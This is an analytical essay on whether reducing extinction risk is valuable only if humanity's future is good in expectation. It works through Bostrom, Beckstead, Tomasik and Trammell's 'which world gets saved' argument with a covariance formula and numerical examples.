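# Does the value of reducing extinction risk depend on whether the future is good in expectation?

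## The question and the quantities it involves

Human extinction means that humanity dies out and leaves no descendants. Since the early 2000s some philosophers, and more recently some economists, have argued that lowering its probability is among the most valuable things anyone can do. Their usual reason is that extinction would prevent the existence of all the people who might live later, more than that it would harm people alive today. If humanity survives the next few centuries, it may last for millions of years, perhaps settle other planets, and include vastly more people than have lived so far.

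*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025) finds that the best-known versions of the argument for reducing extinction risk tend to rest on the claim that the expected value of the long-term future is both very large and positive. The "positive" part often goes unstated. Critics reply that the future may hold more misery than happiness, in which case a longer future would be worse. Many on both sides assume that whether the future is good settles what to do about extinction.

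If the future were bad in expectation, would preventing extinction be wrong? If it were good in expectation, would preventing extinction be right whatever the cause?

### Basic terms

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, an even chance of 100 units of some good or nothing has an expected value of 50, which is higher than the value of 30 units for certain. Most people would still think it permissible to take the 30, and Pettigrew builds on that judgement to argue that morality does not oblige anyone to maximise expected value. Most of the debate uses expected value nonetheless. A future can be good in expectation even if it will probably be bad. For example, a future with a 1% chance of being worth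 +1,000 and a 99% chance of being worth −1 has an expected value of about +9.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the end of the human species is too crude a definition. Humanity will die out eventually because the universe will run down, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. It also would not matter in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or was replaced by beings it had created that were as intelligent and as capable of feeling. Extinction here therefore means that humanity dies out and leaves no descendants, biological or digital. If people had moved their minds into computers before the last human body died, humanity would not be extinct. It is harder to classify a case in which a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, kills everyone and then carries on alone. Whether to call that AI a descendant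 is partly a matter of definition, and the formula below has a separate term for whatever it goes on to do.

*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk. It covers any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, with or without extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime whose technology lets it rule the whole world permanently. An existential catastrophe is bad by definition, since it is a huge loss of what could have been valuable, but the claim that extinction is bad needs an argument. Greaves notes that some people dispute that claim because of how they weigh suffering against happiness, and others because of what humans do to animals.

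A *natural risk* is one that humans don't cause, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. Humanity has faced such risks for its whole history, which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at about 200,000 years in *The Precipice*, an interview with the Future of Life Institute. Human-made risks include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture from the Australian Treasury, classes today's most significant dangers as human-made.

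How good a future is depends on the moral view used to evaluate it. On the *total view*, an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, so adding happy lives makes it better. A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. Suppose a future contains ten lives, nine worth +10 and one worth −20. Its value is 90 − 20 = +70 on the total view, but 90 − 200 = −110 on a view that gives suffering ten times the weight. People who hold these views can agree on every fact about that future and still disagree about whether it should exist. On *person-affecting views*, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody in particular. On a strict version, as the Treasury lecture explains, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but people who never exist lose nothing. The value of the far future then adds little to the case for reducing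 extinction risk, so whether the future is good in expectation hardly matters.

### The value of a small reduction in risk

The simplest statement of the problem is in *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a short 2022 post on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives times the value of the future if it does, plus the chance that humanity dies out times the value of the future if it does. Shifting a little probability from extinction to survival raises this total if survival has the higher value and lowers it if extinction does. Even in this simple model, the result depends on how the two values compare, so the value of survival alone does not settle it. The model also assumes that efforts to reduce extinction risk change only the probabilities, which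 a footnote describes as "obviously not true".

Two refinements make the comparison fit the real choice. It should concern one catastrophe at a time, because nobody works on extinction in general; people track asteroids or screen orders for synthetic DNA. And it should leave room for the work's other effects. Suppose, then, that some effort lowers the chance of a given catastrophe, call it *i*, by a small amount *d*. The gain in expected value is

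**gain = d × (s − c) + q**

- *d* is the fall in probability. If the chance of the catastrophe drops from 10% to 9%, *d* is 0.01.
- *s* is the value of the saved world: the expected value of the future in those worlds where the catastrophe would have happened but for the effort.
- *c* is the value after the catastrophe: the expected value of whatever follows if it does happen, including anything that other species, aliens or AI then do.
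- *q* stands for side effects, meaning everything of value that the work changes apart from the chance of extinction. It is negative if the work does harm.

Each catastrophe has its own *s* and *c*, and each way of working against it has its own *q*. No single author writes the formula in this form; it combines points made separately. The worry about which worlds an effort saves comes from *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018). *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz 2018) discusses both what might follow humanity and what other effects the work might have.

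People who argue about whether the future is good have a different quantity in mind, the value given survival (*F*). This is the expected value of the long-run future if humanity survives, averaged over all the kinds of world we may live in. *F* is the same for all catastrophes. Calling it positive or negative requires a zero point, and the natural one is a universe that contains nothing good or bad. The bracket (*s* − *c*) requires no zero point, since it is a difference between two futures. Greaves treats the value of humanity's future in a similar way, as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Real catastrophes differ in what they leave behind, so a single benchmark cannot represent every *c*.

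### When the sign of the future is enough

The formula shrinks to *d* × *F* if three conditions hold. (It could also do so by luck, if departures from them happened to cancel.)

The saved world must be of average value, so that *s* = *F*. Pettigrew says supporters of extinction prevention may assume that reducing the probability of extinction raises the probabilities of a long happy future and a long miserable one in proportion to their existing values.

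One condition is that nothing of value or disvalue follows the catastrophe, so that *c* = 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the sign of humanity's future settles the matter only if the universe is empty without humanity and stays empty. Other authors build the condition into their models. The Treasury lecture multiplies welfare at each moment by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity lives and 0 forever after. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, begins by stipulating that the total extinction of Earth-originating life has a value of zero. This stipulation is a harmless way to fix the scale, but it becomes a substantive claim when applied to an event that kills only humans or leaves an AI running.

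The work must also have no side effects, so that *q* = 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a button that lowers the risk of extinction and does nothing else. Real programmes usually have other effects. For example, a treaty that makes war less likely may also change how states deal with each other for a century.

In Pettigrew's model, all three conditions hold, or very nearly. Its unit is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. A long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a probability of 1 in 100,000, while a long miserable one is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of 1 in ten million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100 and a negligible value of 10⁴. Middling futures, worth 10¹¹, take up the remaining probability. Averaged over the futures in which humanity survives, this makes *F* about 10¹⁴. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by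 1 in 100,000, and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, therefore gains about 10⁹ units, equivalent to a billion years of life at that level of pleasure. Under these assumptions, the sign of *F* determines whether reducing extinction risk is good, and *F* is so large that even a tiny *d* produces a large gain.

### Two cases in which the signs differ

Now drop one condition at a time. Suppose that three possible worlds in four are cautious, with a future worth +8, and one in four is reckless, with a future worth −4. Nobody can tell which kind this one is. *F* is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = +5, and the future is good in expectation. A certain catastrophe threatens only reckless worlds and would strike 40% of them, which makes its overall probability 10%. A programme brings the 40% down to 36%, so the overall probability falls to 9% and *d* is 0.01. Every world that the programme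 saves is a reckless one, so *s* is −4. With an empty universe after the catastrophe and no side effects,

gain = 0.01 × (−4 − 0) + 0 = −0.04.

Anyone who had multiplied *d* by *F* would have expected +0.05. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that the actual world could be similar, in that averting a catastrophe could be bad on some moral views even though the future is better than extinction in expectation.

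For the opposite case, let the future be bad, with *F* = −3, and let the catastrophe strike all kinds of world alike, so that *s* is −3 as well. After humanity is gone, something worse takes over, and *c* is −5. With the same *d* and no side effects,

gain = 0.01 × (−3 + 5) + 0 = +0.02,

where *d* × *F* would have given −0.03. Survival is bad here, and extinction is worse. Side effects can produce the same reversal with no successor at all. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that even if the future were worse than extinction, reducing the risk could still be good, because the same work also prevents lesser catastrophes that would leave the survivors with a worse future. Put *c* back to 0, let that benefit be worth +0.05, and the gain is again −0.03 + 0.05 = +0.02.

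I chose these numbers to make the signs come apart, and they are no evidence about how often that happens.

### Separate, yet not independent

It would be a mistake to conclude that the value of the future is irrelevant. Dividing the formula by *d* and writing *s* as *F* plus a gap gives

gain ÷ d = F + (s − F) − c + q ÷ d.

*F* still matters, but with three corrections, one for each condition. In the example of the cautious and reckless worlds, raising the value of every possible human future by 5 moves *s* from −4 to +1, which makes the programme worth having. Other things equal, evidence that the future in general will be better is a reason to value prevention more.

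However, some news changes *F* without changing the value of the programme. If only the cautious worlds turn out better than expected, at +12 instead of +8, *F* rises from 5 to 8, but the programme is exactly as bad as before because it never saves a cautious world. Other discoveries move *s* and *c* together. Evidence that any technological civilisation, human or not, tends to mistreat the weak would lower *F*, but it would also lower the value of whatever civilisation came next, so the difference between *s* and *c* might hardly change. Answering one of the two questions therefore does not settle the other, although they are connected through *s*.

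How much they differ depends on the size of the corrections. The last correction can be large even when the side effect is small, because *d* is usually tiny. In Pettigrew's model, a side effect worth a hundred-thousandth of *F* would match the entire direct gain. The size of the corrections also depends on the cause of the catastrophe. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical asteroid that kills everyone and rules out any later civilisation, which is about as close to *c* = 0 as an example can get. This report tests the claim that the three conditions roughly hold for natural events such as asteroid impacts and fail for AI and engineered pandemics.

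## 2002 to 2013: how a good future became the case for preventing extinction

The argument grew out of a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later quoted at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit asks readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everybody. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. They would be right if only deaths mattered, since the total war kills just one more person in every hundred. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because survivors of the 99% war could continue human history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history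 were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

Parfit's reason concerns the length of history, but his conclusion also requires that the survivors recover and that what they go on to do is worth having. Bostrom defends the first premise, since he would expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse unless something specific stood in their way. The second is harder to defend, because someone who expected the rest of history to be mostly misery could accept all of Parfit's facts and still conclude that the war that killed everyone had better long-run effects than the one that left survivors.

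### From counting lives to a rule

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that preventing existential disaster should be a priority. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of such a disaster below 25%. He recommended a rule he called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who might otherwise spend their efforts on projects that feel good but achieve little.

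A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in all, so each century of delay in settling the region would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. His lower figure, which doesn't depend on simulated minds, is 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in total.

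Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could delay settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. For a utilitarian who counts all possible lives, reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four". He accepted that the case is weaker on a person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody now alive will live to see space settled, sudden extinction would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, because each person would lose about 40 years of life.

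The 2013 paper dispenses with space travel and digital minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the planet has room for 10¹⁶ more lives. A cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point is a change in probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiplied together, these give 10⁸ expected lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. (A second sum in the paper, for 10⁵² lives, does not multiply out, as a puzzled reader noticed in the forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. On the paper's own inputs the result should be ten billion times larger than the printed one, so the slip does the argument no harm.)

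### What the sums take for granted

These figures are all numbers of lives, and those lives add value only if they are good. In 2003 Bostrom called it "a weak assumption" that they would be. He wrote that people commonly suppose even present lives are worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But the ability to provide such conditions does not mean that a civilisation would do so, or would do so for all the minds in its power. Bostrom had already included the same premise in a definition in 2002, when he noted that his category of sudden extinctions implicitly assumes "that it is not worse to be alive". In 2013 he simply supposed that lives usually have significant positive value.

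Bostrom recognised that some futures could be worse than nothing. In 2002 he imagined a single digitised person seizing control of the world, with results that might be "worse than worthless". In 2013 he mentioned "hellish" outcomes in a note but did not explore them. Maxipok does not distinguish these outcomes from extinction, because it divides outcomes only into okay and not okay. Suppose that an okay future is worth +100, a hellish one −100 and extinction 0, and that a world saved from a plague has a 30% chance of an okay future and a 70% chance of a hellish one. Maxipok favours stopping the plague, because doing so raises the probability of an okay outcome. But the saved world has an expected value of 30 − 70 = −40, which is worse than extinction. The rule is safe only if futures are either very good or close to worthless, a condition that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026)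 examines and rejects.

Bostrom also treats the universe as empty, or nearly empty, after human extinction. He measures the loss from a catastrophe by the value that would have existed without it, and subtracts nothing for what comes afterwards. For the Earth, he gives two reasons. Another intelligent species might evolve in the billion years available, but he thought this "very far from certain", and less likely still if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. Even if one did evolve, its intelligence wouldn't guarantee that it had the qualities people value. He was more cautious about the rest of the universe. In a note to the 2003 paper, he concedes that the larger the region, the less certain it is that aliens will not have settled part of it first. His 2002 list of sudden extinctions also includes a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculating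 device. The universe would not be empty in that case, but his calculations leave out whatever the machine does next.

The third premise is that the saved world is an average one. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives stays the same whether the averted catastrophe is an asteroid impact or a war. Bostrom recognized that preventing one disaster leaves people exposed to others, and said the value of prevention must be estimated on the condition that humanity also avoids those. But he did not ask whether worlds prone to one kind of catastrophe differ from the rest. He came closest when he remarked that it is not "a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one might pre-empt a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. In such a world, *s* would be lower than *c*.

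### Beckstead's open question

Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out the reasoning in numbered steps. The first is that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. The second is that, if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. The third is that some actions can be expected to alter humanity's long-run path by more than a ridiculously small amount. The thesis concludes that what matters most is doing what is best for that path. The second step moves from the future's length to its value, which works only if the future is good on average.

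Beckstead asked directly whether the expected value of the future might be negative, and named Parfit and Schopenhauer among the serious people who had wondered whether the world's suffering and injustice outweigh all the good. He thought that history had been worth it, that human well-being had risen for centuries and that the expected value was positive. "But this is an open question", he added, and he invited stronger arguments on either side. Most attempts to supply them date from 2018 and later. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, quotes the passage as a brief exception and says that the assumption of a positive expected value otherwise went largely unstated. That is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who stated the assumption in all three papers, though he never defended it for more than a few sentences.

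Beckstead's thesis also departs from Bostrom by concluding that people should focus on changing humanity's trajectory, a broader goal than minimising existential risk. This advice depends less on the future being good in expectation, because someone who expects a bad future still has reason to make it less bad.

### Tomasik: a bad future, and prevention that may still help

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had by then reached the opposite view of the future. In work from 2011 to 2013, he estimated a probability of about 70% that settling space would do more harm than good. A civilisation spread across the galaxy would have enormous computing power, and he expected it to use some of it, through cruelty, ideology or indifference, to simulate minds that suffer. It might also spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets. The remaining 30% covered better possibilities,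 such as humans restraining crueller alien civilisations or rescuing suffering animals elsewhere, though he thought humans were more likely to spread wildlife than to help it. He would have pressed a button that stopped the settlement of space and did nothing else.

Yet Tomasik did not conclude that work on extinction risk was harmful, because no such button exists. Organisations in the field work on nuclear war, pandemics and failures of government, and most such disasters would leave survivors. The survivors might be more frightened and aggressive, and care less about anyone outside their group. If their descendants settled space, the result could be far worse than if a gentler society had done so. Tomasik thought the worst futures could be orders of magnitude worse than a typical bad one, so a small change in the character of the surviving civilisation could matter more than a small change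 in the chance of survival.

He worked through an example about nuclear war. Let a bad settlement of space be worth −1 and a good one +1, which gives an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The chance that a nuclear winter permanently halts technology, and with it any settlement, is 0.004. For each such halt there are about 40 nuclear disasters that civilisation survives, with a combined probability of 0.16. Suppose that a survivable disaster makes the future worse by 0.05 on average, perhaps because it carries a 5% chance of a future worth −2 instead of −1, and that the chance of settling space is 0.2. Preventing all these disasters then has a side effect worth 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016. In the terms of the formula,

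gain = 0.004 × (−0.4 − 0) + 0.0016 = 0.

Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers so that they would cancel, though he found them plausible. His calculation makes prevention look worse than it should. He multiplied the side effect, but not the direct harm, by the 0.2 chance of settling space, which assumes that every world saved from a permanent halt would settle. If the same 0.2 applies to those worlds, the direct harm shrinks to 0.00032 and the gain becomes +0.00128. On these assumptions, someone who expects settlement to be bad should welcome work to prevent nuclear war.

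Tomasik's argument depends heavily on the 0.05. His main evidence was that poorer, sicker and more chaotic societies in the past had also been more violent and less caring. He granted that it is a leap from this pattern to the treatment of simulated minds in the far future. He also considered whether hardship might deepen concern for suffering, since many of the people he knew who shared his priorities had been through trauma or depression. But he guessed that widespread instability has the opposite effect, because people who are busy saving themselves have little room for moral reflection. He was more troubled by the possibility that no single authority will ever gain lasting control of civilisation. In that case, competition might eliminate whatever values the survivors hold, and preserving a humane society now would hardly affect the far future.

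On 19 March 2013 he added a note saying he had become less convinced by his argument and more worried that reducing extinction risk might cause astronomical suffering in expectation. He still said he hoped to learn more, and he did not treat a bad future as settling the question on its own.

The balance also varies with the cause of the catastrophe. By Tomasik's own arithmetic, the break-even point is 40 survivable disasters for every fatal one; with the correction above, it is 8. He named physics disasters as a possible exception to his reassurance. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a particle accelerator might tip space itself into a lower-energy state, producing a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. Such a disaster has no milder, survivable version, and reviewing accelerator experiments does little to make nations kinder. With the ratio of survivable to fatal disasters near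 zero, only the direct effect is left, and anyone who expects a bad future would consider that effect harmful. Tomasik was also more wary of work on nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, because the danger seemed mainly technical, with fewer social effects. He set asteroids aside as probably too small a risk to matter.

AI fitted neither pattern, because Tomasik could not tell whether an AI that seized control in pursuit of some pointless goal would be better or worse than one that served human purposes. The first might have fewer scruples about creating suffering minds, or it might convert the solar system into paperclips and stop there. This uncertainty is about *c*, which his nuclear example had set to zero. That example also gives every rescued world the same value as the average world, −0.4, so Tomasik and Bostrom made the same assumption about *s*.

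## 2018: the worlds saved by preventing a catastrophe may differ from the average

In November 2018 Philip Trammell, a doctoral student in economics at Oxford and a research associate at the Global Priorities Institute, published *Which World Gets Saved*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He questioned the assumption, shared by Bostrom and Tomasik, that a rescued world is an average one. His argument does not depend on either of two common objections to work on existential risk, that the future might hold more pain than pleasure and that improving the future might do more good than securing it.

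An effort to prevent a catastrophe changes the outcome only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. For example, work to prevent a nuclear war achieves nothing in a world that was never going to have one, however good that world's future. All the benefit comes from worlds that were heading for war, and those worlds may have worse futures than most. Trammell reported that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord both told him they had not thought of this point.

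One reader wondered whether Trammell meant a civilisation that narrowly survives a pandemic and then stalls in chaos. Trammell accepted this as an extreme case. He wrote that bunkers full of canned beans would save the world only after bombs had destroyed most of it, and that nobody could expect much of what came next. Tomasik's worry about frightened and aggressive survivors concerned this kind of case. But Trammell's argument also covers a war that is prevented before anyone is hurt, even though people may never learn how close it came. If the effort to prevent it made the difference, the world is probably more prone to nuclear war than people had supposed, which "doesn't bode well for the future".

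### Peaceful and violent worlds

Trammell's example is an open question about human psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker has described a long decline in violence. This decline may continue until people live in permanent peace, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep causing world wars and mass torture. If the first hypothesis is more likely and leads to a very good future, while the second leads to a very bad one, the future is good in expectation. But human rage is most likely to end the world if the second hypothesis is true, in which case extinction would be better than survival. Trammell compares the risk of world war to a fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn".

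Someone who accepted all this would want to deflect asteroids, which threaten peaceful and violent worlds alike. But they might oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear catastrophe, because its successes would mostly save violent worlds. Trammell presented this as the extreme case. He also described a milder one, in which both kinds of world have good futures but one is better, so preventing some catastrophes deserves more effort than preventing others.

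A commenter complained that the example misrepresents Pinker, who thinks people have plenty of violent instincts and credits the decline in violence to trade, social norms and the growing power of women. Trammell replied that his hypothesis concerned how far the decline could go, whether violence has no lower limit or can never fall below, say, one world war per century. This clarification makes the extreme case harder to believe, because a century with one world war could still contain far more happiness than misery. A violent world might therefore be worth much less than a peaceful one without being worse than nothing.

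### How far the saved world departs from the average

Trammell's post contains no algebra, but a few lines of algebra can generalize his point. Let *V* be the value of the future in a given kind of world if a particular catastrophe does not happen. Let *r* be the probability that the catastrophe happens in that kind of world if nobody makes the effort to prevent it. Let E[ ] be the average over all kinds of world, weighted by probability, so that *F* = E[*V*].

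Suppose that the effort removes the same fraction *k* of the risk everywhere. In each kind of world, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe rises by *k* × *r*. If nothing of value follows the catastrophe, the expected value of that world rises by *k* × *r* × *V*. (Trammell builds this condition into his definition of existential risk, as an event that brings the value of future civilisation to roughly zero.) Averaged over all the kinds of world, the gain is *k* × E[*V* × *r*], and the overall probability of the catastrophe falls by *d* = *k* × E[*r*]. The value of the saved world, *s*, is the gain divided by *d*. The fraction *k* cancels, which leaves

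**s = E[V × r] / E[r] = F + Cov(V, r) / E[r]**

Cov(*V*, *r*) is the *covariance* of value and risk, which measures whether the two tend to rise and fall together. Each kind of world has a value that differs from the average value by some amount, and a risk that differs from the average risk by some amount. The covariance is the average, across all kinds of world, of the product of these two differences. It is negative if more dangerous worlds tend to have worse futures, and positive if they tend to have better ones. If risk and value are unrelated, it is zero and the saved world is an average one.

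Suppose the world has a 0.7 probability of being peaceful, with a future worth +100, and a 0.3 probability of being violent, with a future worth −100. Then *F* = 70 − 30 = +40. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either kind of world, so the covariance is zero and *s* is also +40.

War is different because its probability depends on the type of world. Suppose it is 2% in a peaceful world and 20% in a violent one. The average risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074, and the average of value times risk is 0.7 × 0.02 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.20 × 100 = −4.6. Dividing the second figure by the first gives *s* ≈ −62. The covariance gives the same answer, since −7.56 / 0.074 ≈ −102 and 40 − 102 = −62. The result is negative because a world in which war would have broken out has an 81% probability of being violent, although only 30% of all worlds are. Preventing the war is therefore bad in expectation,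 even though the future is good in expectation.

If the violent future is worth +20 instead of −100, *F* rises to 76 and *s* becomes (1.4 + 1.2) / 0.074 ≈ 35. Preventing war is now worth doing, but removing a percentage point of war risk is worth less than half as much as removing a percentage point of asteroid risk. Preventing war can have negative value only if some of the worlds at risk have futures that are worse than nothing.

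(*F* here weights the two kinds of world by their probability today. In the first example, someone who learned that humanity had got through the danger of war would have reason to think the world peaceful, and would value its future at about 48. The gap between that figure and −62 is wider still.)

### The effort matters as well as the catastrophe

This assumes that the effort cuts the risk of war by the same proportion in every world. Suppose instead that it cuts the risk by one percentage point in every world, perhaps by repairing a fault in a warning system they all share. The risk falls from 2% to 1% in peaceful worlds and from 20% to 19% in violent ones. Of the worlds saved, 70% are peaceful and 30% violent, the same as among all worlds. The average value of a saved world is again +40, although the catastrophe is the same war as before.

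| Effort | Risk in peaceful worlds | Risk in violent worlds | Fall in overall risk (*d*) | Gain in expected value | Value of the saved world (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve an asteroid risk of 1% | 1% → 0.5% | 1% → 0.5% | 0.5 points | +0.2 | +40 |
| Halve the risk of war | 2% → 1% | 20% → 10% | 3.7 points | −2.3 | −62 |
| Take one point off the risk of war | 2% → 1% | 20% → 19% | 1 point | +0.4 | +40 |

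(The asteroid risk in the table is far above the real one, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

So *s* depends as much on the effort as on the catastrophe. It depends on which worlds the effort makes safer, and the general formula uses the size of the reduction in risk in place of *r*. A fallout shelter that works in a fixed share of wars saves mostly violent worlds. A disarmament treaty that only cooperative states would sign saves mostly peaceful ones, and if it lowered the risk in peaceful worlds alone, *s* would be +100. An organisation that does several of these things has no single *s*, and knowing that it works on nuclear war is not enough to tell whether its work is good.

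### A later version, with shorter futures

Trammell returned to the argument in a 2025 report for Forethought, written with MacAskill, which MacAskill (2026) reposted as *Supplement*. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world can expect to achieve 19% of the value of the best feasible future and a badly run one 1%, so the average is 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the first and 38% in the second. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value of its future is 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is still good, but about a fifth as good as the 10% average suggests. The figures are invented, but they reflect the judgement that a world which nearly destroys itself is probably "a shambles in other ways, too".

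MacAskill and Trammell admit that the covariance might be positive in some cases. For instance, if computers can in principle become far more capable than they are now, an AI takeover may be more likely, but a future without one may also be more valuable. They find this argument weaker than the one about badly run worlds, mainly because they are unsure how strong these two correlations are. They still call the matter debatable.

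A footnote in the same report gives another reason why *s* can fall below *F*, which applies even if all worlds are equally pleasant. Nobody knows how high the yearly risk of catastrophe is. Someone who prevents a catastrophe probably did so in a world where the risk is high year after year, and something else may soon destroy that world. If each century of survival in the peaceful and violent worlds is worth +1, and their risks of 2% and 20% recur every century, a peaceful world lasts 50 centuries on average and a violent one 5, so *F* = 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 = 36.5. The value of the saved world is only 13.5. Differences in length can make prevention much less valuable, but they cannot make it harmful, because a short good future is still better than none.

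Some readers of the original post used this sort of reasoning to work out what else a saved world would need. One commenter observed that if a programme against bioterrorism prevents extinction, the world must contain people who want to cause enormous harm and are able to. They could turn to another technology next, so it may be better to guard against such people in general than against one biological technique. In a 2022 comment, Lukas Gloor similarly suggested that research on keeping AI systems under control matters most where somebody would otherwise build a misaligned one, so it should be combined with efforts to make developers more careful.

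### How large the gap is likely to be

The correction to *F* is the product of three factors: the correlation between value and risk (from −1 to +1), the typical spread of *V* around its average, and the typical spread of *r* as a multiple of the average risk. In the first war example, the correlation is −1, the spread of value is about 92, and the spread of risk is about 1.1 times the average. Their product is the −102 found above. Most of the objections in the thread are reasons to think that one of these factors is small.

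#### Many catastrophes would be accidents

One commenter pointed out that much of the danger seems to come from accidents, and an accidental nuclear war would not be a sign of a violent future. Trammell replied that as long as some of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work is directed against deliberate attacks, it still saves violent worlds disproportionately. But he called the objection a good point and conceded that there may not be much difference between the organisation's work and asteroid deflection.

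This concession matters a lot in the example. If accidents are equally likely in both kinds of world, preventing one is worth +40 per unit of probability, while preventing a deliberate war is worth −62. An organisation that cuts both risks by the same fraction then does more good than harm if accidents make up more than about 61% of the total risk, a high but not absurd share. But accidents are probably more likely in a violent world, because people there would keep more weapons on alert and be quicker to treat a false alarm as an attack. Even an accident is therefore evidence that a world is violent.

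#### People can change

The longest objection was that the argument assumes a fixed human nature. If situations shape behaviour, or if people differ greatly from one another, then one person being about to start a nuclear war is little evidence of how humanity will behave over thousands of years. The commenter credited a similar point to another participant, Cameron Meyer Shorb. They thought there might be reliable ways to temper violent inclinations within a decade, and that changes to human biology could achieve far more over centuries. On this view, giving Trammell's argument too much weight would be like letting a child keep a gun because any accident would only prove that the child had always been reckless.

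The reply is a strong one, because the value of a saved world depends on its whole future, not on its condition when it is saved. If a violent world has about a 38% chance of later becoming peaceful, and is then worth +100, the value of the saved world rises to zero, but *F* also rises to 63. The possibility of change therefore raises both values, and they become equal only if change is certain. It is also unclear why the power to reshape human nature would always be used to make people gentler, since a violent government might prefer to make them obedient.

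Trammell agreed that this was a good reason not to rely on his nuclear example, but maintained that the general point might still hold for other reasons, such as beliefs about technological development. The commenter doubted this and asked for counterexamples. Physics may limit what technology can do, but whether people use it well again seemed to depend on psychology, which can change. One possible counterexample is Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which a user called MichaelA mentioned elsewhere in the thread in 2020. It holds that there is some level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. How easily a small group can build a weapon that kills millions is largely a fact about nature. If it is very easy, the danger will recur however kind most people become, and the surveillance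 needed to contain it may also make the future worse.

#### The value of the future may not vary much

Another commenter guessed that there is little need to ask which world gets saved, because very general considerations determine most of the long-run value. In the commenter's view, beings tend to seek what makes them happier, there is not much reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure, and rewards and recreation should outweigh punishment and torture. If so, all kinds of world have good futures of roughly similar value, so the spread of *V* is small and minimising existential risk is a fair approximation to doing the most good. The commenter added that all this "needs to be argued for".

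Trammell thought it quite possible that a full analysis would reach this conclusion, but he objected to assuming it in advance. He thought people should do the analysis first unless they are very confident or think disaster is very near. Someone else proposed that a few people study the philosophy while most work on preventing the catastrophes that would end such study, and Trammell agreed.

The general considerations are better evidence that *s* is positive than that *s* = *F*. In the second war example, both kinds of world have good futures, as the commenter expects, yet preventing war is worth less than half of what the average future would suggest. The considerations also leave out victims who have no power. A society can pursue its own happiness very effectively while treating animals or digital minds terribly, and societies may differ greatly in whether they do.

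#### The argument may be too uncertain to use

One commenter raised a practical objection, doubting that the question deserved more than a few days of study, because it soon leads to others that nobody can answer, such as what a society would be like after recovering from an engineered plague. Gloor had often used Trammell's reasoning to compare ways to improve the long-run future, but was not sure that it had ever produced a useful conclusion. He also suggested applying the argument to itself, since it is useful only in worlds where people begin with wide uncertainty about what matters, and people that uncertain are unlikely to achieve much.

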